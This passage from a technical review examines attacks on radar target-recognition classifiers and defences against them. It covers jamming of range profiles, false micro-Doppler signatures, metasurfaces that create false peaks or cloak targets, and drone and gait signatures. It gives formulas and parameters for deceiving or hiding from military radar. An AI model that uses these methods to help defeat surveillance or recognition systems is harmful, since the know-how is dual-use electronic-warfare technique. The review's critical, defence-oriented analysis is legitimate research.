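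Gao and colleagues mainly criticize the attack for ignoring the target's changing orientation. They want any future search for vulnerable cells to account for the viewing angle. Cells that are vulnerable in one profile may no longer be vulnerable after the target turns slightly, so the jammer would need either a new solution or one that works across a range of angles.

Alignment raises a similar problem. Some software lines up profiles by their centre of energy. In a profile that fills 63 cells evenly, an added peak at the far end with a fifth of the profile's energy would move that centre by about five cells, so the software would shift the whole profile before classifying it. This shift could help or ruin the attack, but an experiment that adds pulses after alignment would miss it.

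### What ordinary jamming does to the classifiers

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested range-profile networks under jamming that required no knowledge of the network. All three simulated the jamming, and two added it to measured aircraft profiles. They expressed its strength as a signal-to-jamming ratio, the energy of the target's echo divided by that of the jamming, in decibels. At −10 dB, the jamming has ten times the energy of the echo.

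| Jamming | Targets | Ordinary networks | Jamming-aware network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted-sampling, settings seen in training | 5 measured airliner types | 88–95% | 97% |
| Interrupted-sampling, new settings | The same | 72–82% | 89% |
| Noise in half the radar's band, −50 dB | 6 simulated aircraft | 17% | 85–88% |
| One to four types at once, mostly −10 to 0 dB | 12 simulated aircraft | 48–86% | 94% |
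| One to four types at once, −15 to −5 dB | 3 measured aircraft | 81–95% | 96% |

These results do not include separate scores for clean profiles, so they show how the networks compare under jamming but not how much jamming lowers their performance.

The interrupted-sampling results come from *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*. This kind of jammer records a slice of the pulse, sends it back while the rest of the pulse is still arriving, and repeats the process. The radar in the study responds by blanking the moments when the jamming is strongest. Because the pulse sweeps steadily through its band, regular gaps in time are also regular gaps in frequency, and they produce ghost copies of the entire range profile:

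$$y'(t) \propto \sum_n y\!\left(t-\frac{n}{T_f}\right)\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{n\tau_f}{T_f}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the clean profile, $T_f$ the spacing of the gaps in frequency and $\tau_f$ the width of each surviving stretch. If half of the band survives, the nearest ghost on either side has 64% of the true profile's amplitude, the second vanishes and the third has 21%. Much of the distortion in these profiles therefore comes from the processing meant to remove the jamming.

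The jamming-aware network receives a second input showing what a single ideal reflector would look like after the same blanking, which gives it a template for the ghosts. On new jamming settings, it scored 89.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best of five existing networks. (The paper reports a lead of 8.7 points, but the scores in its table give 7.2.) Accuracy fell to 81.9% without both the template and a training method that groups profiles of the same aircraft together, so these two additions account for almost all of the lead.

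The existing networks had also been trained on jammed profiles. They lost 13 to 19 points when the jammer's settings changed, and the jamming-aware network lost eight. An opponent could exploit this by using settings the radar's designers had not anticipated, without computing a gradient.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Radar HRRP Recognition under Non-uniform Jamming*, simulated a radar that hops between 16 frequency bands while noise fills eight of them. At −50 dB, where the noise has 100,000 times the energy of the echo, a residual network and a transformer both fell to 16.7%, which is chance for six aircraft. A Wiener filter, a standard method that long predates deep learning, restored accuracy to 78% and 82%. It multiplies each frequency $k$ by

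$$H(k) = \frac{P_s(k)}{P_s(k)+P_j(k)}$$

where $P_s$ is the power of the target's signal and $P_j$ that of the jamming. In a heavily jammed band this factor is nearly zero, and in a clean band it is one.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the filter with a small module that learns the weights during training, and reached 85% and 88%. On the residual network, the module's advantage over the filter grew from 1.5 points at −30 dB to 9.9 points at −60 dB. The recovery is possible because half of the bands contain no jamming. The plain networks failed even though enough information remained to identify most of the aircraft, so their failure reflects the missing filter more than the power of the noise. If noise this strong had covered all 16 bands, any recogniser would have had little to recover.

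Zhao and colleagues combined up to four kinds of jamming. Three replay the radar's pulse in slices, in a different order or mixed with noise, and the fourth sends a series of faster frequency sweeps. They retrained every competing network on jammed profiles, and the best of these correctly identified 86% of the profiles of 12 simulated aircraft. Their own network, JointHRRP-Net, tries to separate the target's profile from the jamming and then classifies the target. It averaged 94%, with close to 90% when the jamming had ten times the echo's energy (a signal-to-jamming ratio of −10 dB) and about 76% when the noise was equally strong.

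The network still scored 89% without the step that separates the two signals, so that step was not the main source of the improvement. Removing the part that relates distant range cells to one another lowered accuracy further, to 83%. The simulation may make separation too easy, because it appears to add the jamming to the target's profile as plain amplitudes, whereas real waves interfere and can cancel part of the target's echo.

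The same jamming reduced accuracy much less on measured data from three aircraft. An ordinary convolutional network was still 95% accurate when the jamming had three to 32 times the energy of the echo. Universal perturbations and a few well-placed pulses can fool networks on a similarly easy three-aircraft problem, but the comparison is indirect because those networks had not trained on jammed profiles. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested an optimised perturbation against a jamming-aware network.

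An optimised perturbation needs far less energy than ordinary jamming if it arrives as intended. However, ordinary jamming needs no surrogate network, doesn't have to match the phase of the echo, and can also hide the target or disrupt tracking. The perturbation therefore has the greatest advantage when the attacker wants the radar to keep tracking an apparently normal target but misclassify it. Even then, the repeater must overcome the usual defences, which Calatrava and colleagues divide into preventing the jammer from altering the radar's processing, detecting the deception, and reducing its effect. A jamming-aware network is in the last group, while changing the pulse unpredictably is a form of prevention that would stop a repeater from placing false peaks in front of itself.

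### A false vehicle with moving parts

A repeater can also falsify a micro-Doppler signature. Shi and co-authors proposed a way to do this against continuous-wave radars that monitor ground vehicles in *Deception jamming method based on micro-Doppler effect for vehicle target* (2016). Earlier methods reproduced only the overall motion of a false vehicle. From some viewing angles, a real vehicle's signature also includes the motion of its parts, so a false one without it would look suspicious.

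The principle follows from the phase of an echo. To imitate a point whose distance from the radar is $R(t)$, the jammer multiplies the radar's signal by

$$e^{-j4\pi R(t)/\lambda}, \qquad R(t) = R_0 - vt + r(t)$$

where $v$ is the false vehicle's speed towards the radar and $r(t)$ is the extra movement of the part. Summing several such signals gives a body and a set of moving parts.

The older methods left out the motion of parts such as wheels. When a vehicle drives towards the radar at 10 m/s, the top of each wheel moves forward at 20 m/s and the point touching the road is momentarily still. At 10 GHz, the body produces a Doppler shift of 667 Hz, while the rims spread energy from zero to about 1,330 Hz. A jammer that imitated only the overall motion would produce a single line at 667 Hz.

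This is imitation and does not depend on the classifier being a neural network, since a person reading the spectrogram or a classifier based on simple measurements would face the same false evidence. A more accurate classifier might be easier to fool, because it would recognise the added wheel motion as typical of a vehicle. Shi and co-authors tested the method only in simulation. The real vehicle's echo also remains unless something hides it, so the radar may detect two vehicles instead of misidentifying one.

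### Obscuring a person from passive Wi-Fi radar

A passive radar uses reflections of someone else's signal instead of transmitting its own. An outsider's receiver can use Wi-Fi in this way to pick up the micro-Doppler signatures of people moving near an access point. *Obfuscation of Human Micro-Doppler Signatures in Passive Wireless RADAR* (Argyriou, 2023) proposes that the access point disguise these signatures to protect people's privacy. An earlier system, PhyCloak, did something similar with a separate relay, which had to be synchronised with the transmitter.

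The smearing method multiplies the Wi-Fi signal by

$$x_{\mathrm{sp}}(t) = \exp\!\left(j\,\frac{\delta f}{f_m}\sin(2\pi f_m t)\right)$$

which makes its frequency swing back and forth by $\delta f$, $f_m$ times a second. If the swing is faster than the movement of the limbs and at least as wide as their Doppler shifts, it blurs the walking pattern into a broad band. In the simulation, people walking at 0.8 and 1.5 m/s produced clearly different spectrograms before smearing and featureless ones afterwards. The changes are slow by Wi-Fi standards, so an ordinary receiver should still be able to decode the data.

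The other method falsifies the speed by giving each of the signal's frequency components a slowly changing phase, as though the transmitter were moving at a speed $v_{\mathrm{sp}}$. A path whose length changes at speed $v$ then appears to change at $v - v_{\mathrm{sp}}$. In the published example, this made the signature resemble that of a person walking faster. However, the shift is the same for all paths, so the differences in speed between parts of the body remain, and a recogniser that relied on those differences could still work.

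There is a gap in the reasoning behind both methods. The receiver that Argyriou describes forms its spectrogram from the squared magnitude of the channel's response $H$. The false signals change only the phase and affect every path almost identically, so

$$|x_{\mathrm{sp}}H|^2 = |H|^2$$

and squaring should remove them. The smeared spectrograms avoid the problem because Argyriou computed them from the raw received signal, which keeps its phase. The falsified-speed spectrogram does come from the squared response, and the formulas do not explain why it changes.

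Where the phase does survive, smearing destroys the visible pattern for any recogniser that uses the spectrogram, whether or not it is a neural network. Argyriou judged this from the spectrograms alone, but a later simulation by Loupa, Argyriou and Liu, described above, showed the corresponding collapse in a classifier's accuracy. However, a receiver that also records the signal arriving directly from the access point could cancel the false shifts, because they appear in both that signal and the reflections. Smearing also requires control of the transmitter that illuminates the person, which a target facing an ordinary radar lacks because the radar supplies its own signal.

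## Changing the range profile through shape, reflectors and coatings

The owner can change a target's echo without transmitting anything by reshaping a surface, attaching a reflector, applying an absorbing coating, or covering part of the target with a panel whose reflection changes during the pulse.

### How a physical change appears in the profile

At the high frequencies used for target recognition, a rigid object's echo is approximately the sum of the echoes from its scattering centres. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, write the sum for frequency $f$ and viewing angle $\theta$ essentially as

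$$E(f,\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n(f,\theta)\,e^{-j4\pi f r_n(\theta)/c}$$

Here $A_n$ is the complex strength of centre $n$, and $r_n$ is its distance from the middle of the target along the line of sight. An inverse Fourier transform over the radar's band turns this sum into a range profile with a peak near each $r_n$. Moving a centre changes $r_n$, a new reflector adds a term, and a coating reduces $|A_n|$.

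Suppose a scattering centre with an echo amplitude of 1 is the only scatterer in its range cell. Someone attaches a reflector with an amplitude of 0.5, placed 7.5 cm farther from the radar and 1 m to the side. The reflector's echo travels an extra 15 cm, which is five wavelengths at 10 GHz, so the two echoes reinforce each other and raise the cell's amplitude to about 1.5. If the target turns by 0.43 degrees, the reflector moves another 7.5 mm away and the extra path becomes 5.5 wavelengths. The echoes then partly cancel, and the amplitude falls to about 0.5. Switching the radar to 11 GHz without the turn would have the same effect, because 15 cm is 5.5 wavelengths at that frequency.

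A coating can similarly strengthen the echo in a range cell. If two centres with amplitudes of 1 and 0.8 are half a cycle out of phase, their cell has an amplitude of 0.2. A coating that weakens the smaller echo by 10 dB reduces its amplitude to 0.25 and raises the cell's to 0.75. Normalisation restores the profile's overall size, so a coating that weakens every centre equally only makes the profile noisier.

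Normalisation also spreads the effect of a strong reflector over the whole profile. If an An-26 fills 63 cells evenly and a reflector makes one of them five times as high, the total energy rises from 63 units to 87. After normalisation, the other 62 cells are each about 15% lower, although those parts of the aircraft are unchanged.

The strength of a single centre can vary too. Gao and colleagues describe the attributed scattering centre model, which relates an echo to the type of structure that produces it. Leaving out its position and a minor angular term, the strength is proportional to

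$$\left(\frac{jf}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha}\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{2fL}{c}\sin(\theta-\bar\theta)\right), \qquad \mathrm{sinc}(u)=\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}$$

where $f_c$ is the radar's centre frequency, $\alpha$ depends on the structure's geometry, $L$ is its length and $\bar\theta$ is the direction it faces. For a flat plate seen face-on, $\alpha$ is 1, so its strength varies by only 4% across a 400 MHz band at 10 GHz. Angle matters far more. The main echo from a straight edge 1 m long vanishes once the edge turns 0.86 degrees away from facing the radar. A corner reflector, made of three plates at right angles, sends a strong echo back over a much wider range of directions.

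### Has anyone optimised a shape?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have optimised a target's shape or fittings against a range-profile classifier, and no one has physically demonstrated such an attack. The four range-profile attacks reviewed by Gao and colleagues all changed recorded profiles in software. Gao and colleagues suggest restricting perturbations to echoes that real structures can produce, and describe studies that did this for radar images. Those studies used single images of stationary targets, so they did not track how the perturbation changes when a target moves.

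Goodwin and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, funded by the US Department of Defense, did closely related work but did not test this question. They simulated 715 three-dimensional cylinders, cones, cylinders with domed ends, and hourglass shapes. Half of the samples had a ring, such as a groove, at a random position along the body. The simulated echoes could have provided range profiles, but the researchers combined them into two-dimensional radar images, 1,000 per object, and trained a convolutional network to classify the shapes.

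Some networks were trained on data produced by using FGSM to perturb the complex received signal before the image was formed. Robustness was then measured by changing the finished image. The ordinary network was 89.6% accurate, and changes averaging about 2.0% of the image's L2 norm were enough to alter its answer. The most robust network, which had trained on perturbed signals and had also learned to give similar objects similar internal features, withstood changes up to an average of about 2.2%, but this gain was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

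None of these perturbations corresponded to a modified object. Goodwin and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM slightly changes the whole radar response, and that this change may not match any feature an adversary could add. They leave realistic additions, such as bolts, grooves and antennas, to future work. The random grooves in their data made the objects more varied but were not positioned to cause errors.

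The closest later work is *SAIPAS* (2025), a simulation in which the attacker adds several reflectors to a scene to fool a classifier of radar images. The program adjusts the reflectors over many viewpoints to make the classifier wrong from every direction. This addresses the main weakness of a fixed change, but the result does not transfer directly to range profiles. An image can show a reflector and a scattering centre 5 m to its side as separate points. In a range profile, the two can fall in the same cell, and their interference changes when the target turns by a fraction of a degree.

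Reflectors have an established use at sea as decoys that imitate ships. *A Novel EV-ELM-Based Recognition Method for Ship and Corner Reflector Array* (Fang, Zhang and Hua, 2025) describes arrays of corner reflectors that are hard to tell from ships in a range profile. *Ship HRRP target recognition against decoy jamming based on CNN‐BiLSTM‐SE model* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) considers reflectors close to a real ship, which alter the ship's own profile. Both papers propose trained classifiers to deal with these decoys.

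A range profile projects a two-dimensional arrangement of echoes onto a line, so different targets can look alike from some directions, as Brient and colleagues point out. A few well-placed reflectors could make one target's profile match another's at one angle, but the profiles might not match at the next angle.

### How a switched surface makes false peaks

A time-modulated metasurface is a thin panel of electronically switched reflecting elements that changes the phase or strength of an echo over time. It can create false peaks because of the way radars measure range with a frequency sweep. If the sweep covers a bandwidth $B$ in $T$ seconds, a delayed echo differs in frequency from the signal the radar is sending at that moment. A panel that adds its own frequency shift $f_m$ changes this difference, and the receiver interprets the change as an error in range of

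$$\Delta R = \frac{c f_m T}{2B}$$

A range cell is $c/2B$ long, so the error is $f_m T$ cells, and each full cycle of phase that the panel adds during a pulse moves the peak by one cell. With a rising sweep, an upward frequency shift makes the target appear closer, because each part of the echo resembles a part of the sweep that the radar sent later, and the delay looks shorter than it is.

Kozlov, Vovchuk and Ginzburg (2023), in *Radar Range Deception With Time-Modulated Scatterers*, measured how time modulation changes a scatterer's apparent range in an anechoic chamber. They used a single scatterer made from two antennas and an electronic phase shifter rather than a full metasurface. The stationary scatterer appeared closer or further away than it was, with a range shift proportional to the modulation frequency. The experiment moved one peak in the range profile and did not involve a classifier.

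A smoothly changing phase moves the peak. Abrupt switching produces several peaks at once, because a periodic switching pattern $m(t)$ is a sum of steady frequency shifts:

$$m(t) = \sum_k c_k\,e^{j2\pi k f_m t}$$

The $k$th term puts a copy of the panel's peak $k f_m T$ cells from its true position, with relative amplitude $|c_k|$. If the panel switches the phase of its echo between 0° and 180°, spends equal time in each state, and completes ten cycles during a pulse, false peaks appear ten cells to either side of the true position with 64% of the original amplitude, and weaker ones appear at 30 cells with 21%. The peak at the true position vanishes. If the panel instead spends three quarters of the time in one state, that peak returns at half its original amplitude.

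*Spectral control mechanisms of electromagnetic scattering via time-domain digital coding metasurfaces* (Xu, Xu and Quan, 2026) derives how a periodic pattern divides the energy among these terms and how a random pattern spreads it over a continuous band. *Time-modulated metasurface-based system for the generation of false radar targets* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes switching different elements at different rates to place several false targets more freely.

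### Changing one peak and imitating a whole profile

In *Radar Target Complex High-Resolution Range Profile Modulation by External Time Coding Metasurface*, Yu, Guan and colleagues (2024) placed a metasurface apart from the target, rather than covering the target with it as is usually done. They adjusted the metasurface's switching so that a false peak fell in the same range cell as part of the target. They also controlled the phase of the false echo, which determined whether the target's peak grew or shrank. They demonstrated both effects in simulations and physical experiments.

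The timing of the switching can control this phase. Starting a periodic pattern half a cycle later reverses the sign of its $k=1$ term, which turns reinforcement into cancellation without moving the panel. Of the physical results on range profiles, this comes closest to the increase or decrease in a chosen cell that an adversarial perturbation needs. But Yu and colleagues altered the target's features in general and did not compute the changes from a classifier's gradient. To produce a computed change, the operator would still have to know the relative phase of the two echoes.

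Guo, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Radar Target HRRP Imitation Based on Nonperiodic Time-Coding Digital Metasurface*, imitated the profile of a complex target with a single panel. According to the point-scatterer sum, a real target reflects each frequency in the radar's sweep with a different strength and phase, given by $E(f,\theta)$. A panel that reproduces these strengths and phases in time with the sweep returns nearly the same signal, even though all its elements are in one place. Guo and colleagues derived a nonperiodic switching sequence to do this, and report simulated and measured imitations whose peaks had a cosine similarity of over 90% with the real ones.

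Cosine similarity multiplies two profiles cell by cell, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the profiles' L2 norms. Because amplitudes are never negative, even unrelated profiles score highly, so a score of 90% is weaker evidence of a match than it may seem. Under the Rayleigh distribution, a common statistical model for cells with many overlapping echoes, two unrelated profiles of the same length have an expected similarity of about 79%. Brient and colleagues generated ship profiles from only the ship's length, width and viewing angle, without its identity. On a related measure, their best model scored 0.87 against the closest real profile within two degrees.

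The remaining error could also cause a fragile classifier to give the imitation a third label. If two profiles of unit energy have a similarity of 90%, their difference has an energy of $2 - 2\times0.9 = 0.2$. This is nearly eight times the energy of the perturbation that was enough to flip a typical answer in the linear example. The comparison is rough because Guo and colleagues scored the peaks and not necessarily every cell.

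The abstracts of both metasurface papers describe changes to the range profile but do not mention a trained classifier. Kortz and colleagues tested a trained classifier against their metasurface imitations, but it recognised human activity from Wi-Fi signals.

### Recovering a covered target

Switching can also hide a target. Wang and Caloz (2019) switched a panel between two opposite reflecting states in a pseudo-random order in *Spread-Spectrum Selective Camouflaging based on Time-Modulated Metasurface*. This spread the echo's energy over a wide band, so it fell below the radar's noise at any one frequency. They confirmed the effect in simulations and measurements. A friendly radar that knew the switching sequence could undo the spreading and detect the target.

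The panel scatters the energy across the spectrum without absorbing it, so a hostile radar can recover the target if it works out the sequence from the echo. *Pseudorandom Time-Modulated Metasurface Cloaked Target Detection Based on Encoded Modulation Sequence Reconstruction* (2026) presents a way to do this with a single receiving channel. The radar first combines the echo with a copy of its own sweep, which turns the reflection from an ordinary point into a steady tone. Each change in the panel's state then makes the tone's phase jump by half a cycle. Once the radar has found the jumps, it can remove the modulation by multiplying the signal by the same sequence of +1s and −1s, since $(-1)^2 = 1$.

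The target's unknown distance and speed also affect the phase, so the algorithm has to compensate for them before it can read the sequence. In simulations and physical measurements, it restored the range profile at different switching rates and with several targets present.

*Phase-Coded Passive Jamming Suppression via Squaring Nonlinear Transform and Fractional Fourier Transform* proposes a remedy based on squaring the received signal, which removes a two-state sequence without the radar having to find it. For a target with many scattering centres, however, squaring also multiplies every pair of echoes together, which would add false peaks to the profile. Reconstructing the sequence avoids this problem.

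Panels with more than two phase states need a more general method. *Radar ECCM for Time-Modulated Metasurface-Induced Electromagnetic Camouflage via Phase-Domain Decoupling* (2026) describes one that uses differences in phase behaviour to separate the panel's modulation from the target's echo. In simulations and experiments, it suppressed the false targets and recovered energy from the real one. These results concern detection and signal recovery, so how accurately a classifier would identify a recovered target remains an open question.

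The profile of a partly covered target is harder to restore. Multiplying by the reconstructed sequence restores the echo from the panel but also spreads the echoes from the uncovered parts, which had no modulation to remove. The radar would need to separate the two sets of echoes before rebuilding the full profile.

Changing the transmitted sweep is another defence. Kozlov and colleagues suggest alternating rising and falling sweeps. A steady frequency shift then moves the peak in opposite directions on the two sweeps, and the average gives the true range. Alternating sweeps would not expose the symmetrical false peaks of a two-state panel, because reversing the sweep just swaps them. Changing the sweep rate would move those peaks and leave the real ones in place.

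### Fixed changes against switched surfaces

A fixed reflector or coating needs no power and no knowledge of the radar's pulse. It also stays in place relative to the nearby scattering centres to within millimetres, which a separate jammer can hardly achieve. But the same fitting has to work at every angle and frequency. The effects of a weak reflector nearly cancel over many directions, so a reflector must dominate its range cell to have a dependable effect. It then adds a conspicuous peak to the profile and makes the target easier to detect. Fixed fittings are therefore better suited to decoys and imitation than to small perturbations.

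A switched surface can adapt to the angle and turn its false peaks on or off. It needs power to switch but does not have to generate a radar signal, so its false echoes stay in proportion to the target's own echo as the distance changes. Without an amplifier, the false echoes cannot contain more energy than the surface reflects.

An accurate imitation requires detailed knowledge of the sweep. Suppose a panel imitates the 36.4 m Yak-42 for a radar with a 400 MHz bandwidth, and the radar then doubles its bandwidth without changing the pulse length. The false profile still spans 97 cells, but each cell is now half as long, so the imitated aircraft shrinks to about 18 m. A real Yak-42 would fill 194 of the smaller cells. Random switching requires much less knowledge of the waveform, but it can only hide the target or blur its profile, not imitate a chosen target.

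## Changing the micro-Doppler signature through moving parts and modulated surfaces

The moving parts that produce a micro-Doppler signature usually serve a purpose, such as keeping a drone in the air or letting a person walk. Changing how these parts move can alter the signature, but only to the extent that they can still serve that purpose. Another option is to cover part of the target with a surface that adds its own frequency shifts.

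### What sets a rotor's signature

Through a long enough window, a rotor appears in the spectrogram as evenly spaced lines. Alves Costa, Myint and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Micro-Doppler Signature of Multi-Propeller Drones in Distributed ISAC*, give the spacing of the lines, $\Delta f$, and the width of the whole pattern, $B_D$, essentially as

$$\Delta f = N f_{\mathrm{rot}}, \qquad B_D = \frac{8\pi f_{\mathrm{rot}} L}{\lambda}\,\cos\frac{\beta}{2}\,\sin\psi$$

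where $N$ is the number of blades, $L$ their length and $f_{\mathrm{rot}}$ the number of turns per second. The angle $\psi$ lies between the line of sight and the rotor's axis. The angle $\beta$ separates the transmitter from the receiver as seen from the drone, and is zero for a radar with both in one place. Simulated spectra from their model had a correlation of 0.98 with measurements of a real propeller.

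*Modelling Micro-Doppler Signature of Drone Propellers in Distributed ISAC* (2024) reports spectral lines 50 Hz apart and a tip speed of 26 m/s for a two-bladed propeller turning 25 times a second. A 10 GHz radar viewing that rotor edge-on would receive a pattern about 3.5 kHz wide, with room for about 70 lines. This number is the width divided by the spacing, or $8\pi L/(N\lambda)$, where $L$ is the blade length, $N$ the number of blades and $\lambda$ the radar wavelength. The rotation rate cancels, so spinning the propeller faster widens the pattern without adding lines.

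The spacing between spectral lines is not enough on its own to identify a rotor. A two-bladed rotor at 100 turns a second and a four-bladed rotor at 50 both produce lines 200 Hz apart, but if their blades are equally long, the four-bladed rotor's pattern is half as wide.

The formulas give the positions of the lines but not their strength, which depends on the blade's material and shape and on the radar's frequency. Small drones often have plastic blades, which reflect poorly. In *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis*, Vovchuk, Torgovitsky and colleagues (2025) measured a small hovering quadcopter in an echo-free chamber at six radar frequencies from 2 to 10 GHz. Noise still hid all but one of the rotor lines. With no load, the visible line was at 340 Hz, twice the rotation rate. It was clearest at 7 GHz and barely detectable at 10 GHz, while a simulation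 of a similar blade gave the strongest response near 20 GHz. A change of material that weakens the lines for one radar might therefore have little effect on what another radar detects.

According to *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, the echo from a bird's wings ranges from about as strong as the body's to 10 dB weaker. The difference in echo strength between a drone's propellers and its fuselage is larger.

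### What sets a walker's signature

A walking person produces several overlapping curves. *Extraction of Human Limbs Based on Micro-Doppler-Range Trajectories Using Wideband Interferometric Radar* separates the torso, which gives the strongest echo, from the left and right legs in a recording of someone who kept both arms still. Swinging arms widen the signature, and *Classification of Human Motions Using Micro-Doppler Radar* uses the total width to measure arm swing and the width of the main band to measure the trunk's speed.

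Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gait Classification Based on Micro-Doppler Effect*, reduce a gait to five numbers: the amplitude of the torso's movement, the stride length, the duration of a walking cycle, and the highest speeds of the torso and the feet. Average speed is stride length divided by cycle time, so choosing any two of these three quantities fixes the third.

Limb length also affects the signature. *Time-Frequency Spectral Signature of Limb Movements and Height Estimation* models an arm or a leg as a pendulum, estimates its length from the signature and converts that to height, using average proportions of 0.44 of height for the arm and 0.53 for the leg. Someone 1.72 m tall would have legs about 0.91 m long. A pendulum's natural period grows only with the square root of its length, so legs 10% longer would swing about 5% more slowly, and a deliberate change of pace can easily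 have a larger effect.

### What a target can alter and still work

| Feature of the signature | What sets it | What limits a change |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of rotor lines | Number of blades and rotation rate | The rotors must still support the drone's weight |
| Width of the rotor pattern | Blade length, rotation rate and viewing angle | The same, though a drone can present a different angle |
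| Strength of rotor lines | Blade material and shape, radar frequency | The blades must stay light, stiff and balanced |
| Walker's average Doppler shift | Walking speed and direction | The walker still has to arrive |
| Walker's cycle and outer edges | Pace, stride and arm swing | Comfort and attention |
| Natural swing of the limbs | Limb length | Fixed |

Rotor features are hard to change one at a time. For propellers of the same shape, thrust grows with $f_{\mathrm{rot}}^2L^4$, so a drone of the same weight with blades twice as long would hover at a quarter of the rotation rate. Its micro-Doppler lines would be a quarter as far apart, and the pattern would be half as wide. The review *Securing Your Airspace* cites an example in which lengthening the blades from 17 to 34 cm doubled the Doppler response, but this assumed a constant 30 turns a second. At that rate the longer blades would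 produce about 16 times the thrust, so a drone that hovered with the shorter blades would climb with the longer ones.

Ordinary flying already changes the signature considerably. In Vovchuk and colleagues' experiments, a load of 120 g, the most the drone could safely lift, raised its rotor line from 340 to 430 Hz. In wind, the drone tilted to hold its position and its front and rear rotors turned at different speeds, which split the line in two. The gap grew by 16 Hz for every metre per second of wind, to about 53 Hz at 3.3 m/s, and did not depend on the load. A useful classifier has to recognise drones despite all this variation, so making the rotors turn somewhat faster is unlikely to disguise one.

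A multirotor also cannot slow its blades to a bird's wingbeat rate, because at 20 turns a second instead of 170, the same blades would produce about 1.4% of the thrust.

People can change their signatures more freely by changing how they walk. In *Walking Step Monitoring with a Millimeter-Wave Radar in Real-Life Environment*, a study of health monitoring for the elderly, a volunteer imitated a limp and the radar recorded the altered signature. A limp changes the whole spectrogram by far more than the 16 brightness levels allowed in the gait attack described earlier, but takes only some effort. Faking one would be a natural way to try to avoid recognition by a system that identifies people by their walk. Impersonating a particular person is harder, because the impostor has to reproduce that person's gait with limbs of a different length.

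As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a classifier's gradient to compute a change to a target's moving parts. The closest physical experiment on drone blades had the opposite purpose.

### Stickers on drone blades

To make drones easier to identify, Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues (2026), in *μDopplerTag*, attached foil stickers to the blades of a small quadcopter so that a radar could detect which blades carried them. The quadcopter had four rotors with two blades each, so the presence or absence of a sticker on each blade formed an eight-bit code.

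Each sticker is a small resonator that reflects strongly when parallel to the radar wave's electric field and weakly when perpendicular to it, so its echo peaks twice per turn of the rotor. The changing part of the echo from one tagged blade was about as strong as the echo from the entire drone. Rotor echoes are normally 15 to 20 dB weaker than the body's, according to the review of drone radars cited earlier. If that holds for this drone model, a sticker strengthens the rotor's echo by about 15 to 20 dB, which is a large perturbation of 48 to 64 levels on a grey scale spanning 80 dB.

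(The absolute figures are less certain. Yerushalimov and colleagues give the whole drone a radar cross-section, the standard measure of echo strength, of about 10 square centimetres. Vovchuk and colleagues, who used the same model, give up to 1.5 square metres for a single blade. These differ by a factor of 1,500, so at least one must be wrong, probably in its units.)

Eight digits allow 256 codes, but many produce the same signature because the rotors look the same on radar. Yerushalimov and colleagues measured 43 of the codes with the drone hovering in an echo-free chamber. They made three ten-second recordings of each code, trained a convolutional network on two and tested it on the third. The network correctly identified about 99% of the test samples when the signal was more than 9 dB above the noise. At 0 dB, where signal and noise were equally strong, accuracy was about 10%, compared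 with 2% for guessing.

The errors made physical sense. For example, when two codes differed only in which rear rotor carried one sticker, the network could tell them apart in a clean recording but not in a noisy one.

Outdoors, the researchers tested only seven codes, chosen because they were easy to tell apart. The drone flew straight lines and zigzags within 20 m of the radar, at a height of 1.5 m and with almost no wind. Recognition remained reliable at signal-to-noise ratios down to 7 dB. They produced these ratios by adding artificial noise to the recordings, which imitates a weaker echo but not the clutter and fading of a distant one. They expect a range of several kilometres with a good surveillance radar, although an echo from 5 km is 96 dB weaker than one from 20 m.

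The outdoor test was also easier than the indoor one because its test data overlapped with its training data. The researchers cut each recording into two-second stretches that overlapped by one second, then randomly assigned 80% of the stretches to training. A typical test stretch shares half its samples with the stretch before it and half with the one after, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of these neighbours was in the training set.

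The stickers are meant for cooperative use, in which the drone's owner wants the classifier to be right. Drone rules increasingly require a transmitter that broadcasts the drone's identity and position, and a sticker could provide a backup that needs no power. The study shows that a classifier can identify a passive change to the blades, but it did not test whether such a change can fool one. That test would require showing the tagged drone to a network trained on ordinary drones and birds. Such a network might well recognise the tagged drone more easily than an untagged one, since the stickers strengthen the rotor echoes that birds lack.

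### Cancelling the Doppler shift of a moving plate

A surface can also change the signature without moving. If a panel steadily shifts the phase of its reflection, the echo's frequency shifts as it would if the panel were moving. In 2018, *Programmable time-domain digital-coding metasurface for non-linear harmonic manipulation* proposed using this to deceive radars. Its example was a 156 kHz shift, which corresponds to a speed of 6.5 km/s for a 3.6 GHz radar. Imitating an ordinary speed such as 10 m/s at that frequency requires a shift of only 240 Hz, and therefore much slower switching.

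The same effect can hide motion. Kozlov, Vovchuk and Ginzburg, who later moved a scatterer's apparent range, tested this in *Broadband radar invisibility with time-dependent metasurfaces* (2021). In an echo-free chamber, a conveyor carried a 0.25 m² metal plate, covered by a switchable panel, away from a radar at 3 cm/s. At 1.5 GHz the wavelength is 20 cm, so the motion alone gives a Doppler shift of −0.3 Hz. The panel swept its phase through 330 degrees in the opposite direction, 0.33 times a second. This adds $0.33 \times 330/360 = 0.30$ Hz and almost exactly cancels the shift.

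The plate still reflected plenty of energy, but the radar's software discarded it. Radars that look for moving targets filter out the ground and buildings, in the simplest case by subtracting each echo from the next:

$$y_k = x_k - x_{k-1}$$

The filter outputs zero for an echo whose phase stays the same from pulse to pulse. With the panel switched on at the right rate, the plate's peak disappeared from the filter's output.

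Kozlov and colleagues base the word "broadband" in their title on simulation. In their experiments, they measured one frequency at a time and had to recalibrate the panel for each. The 20% bandwidth they report assumes a component that the experimental panel did not have.

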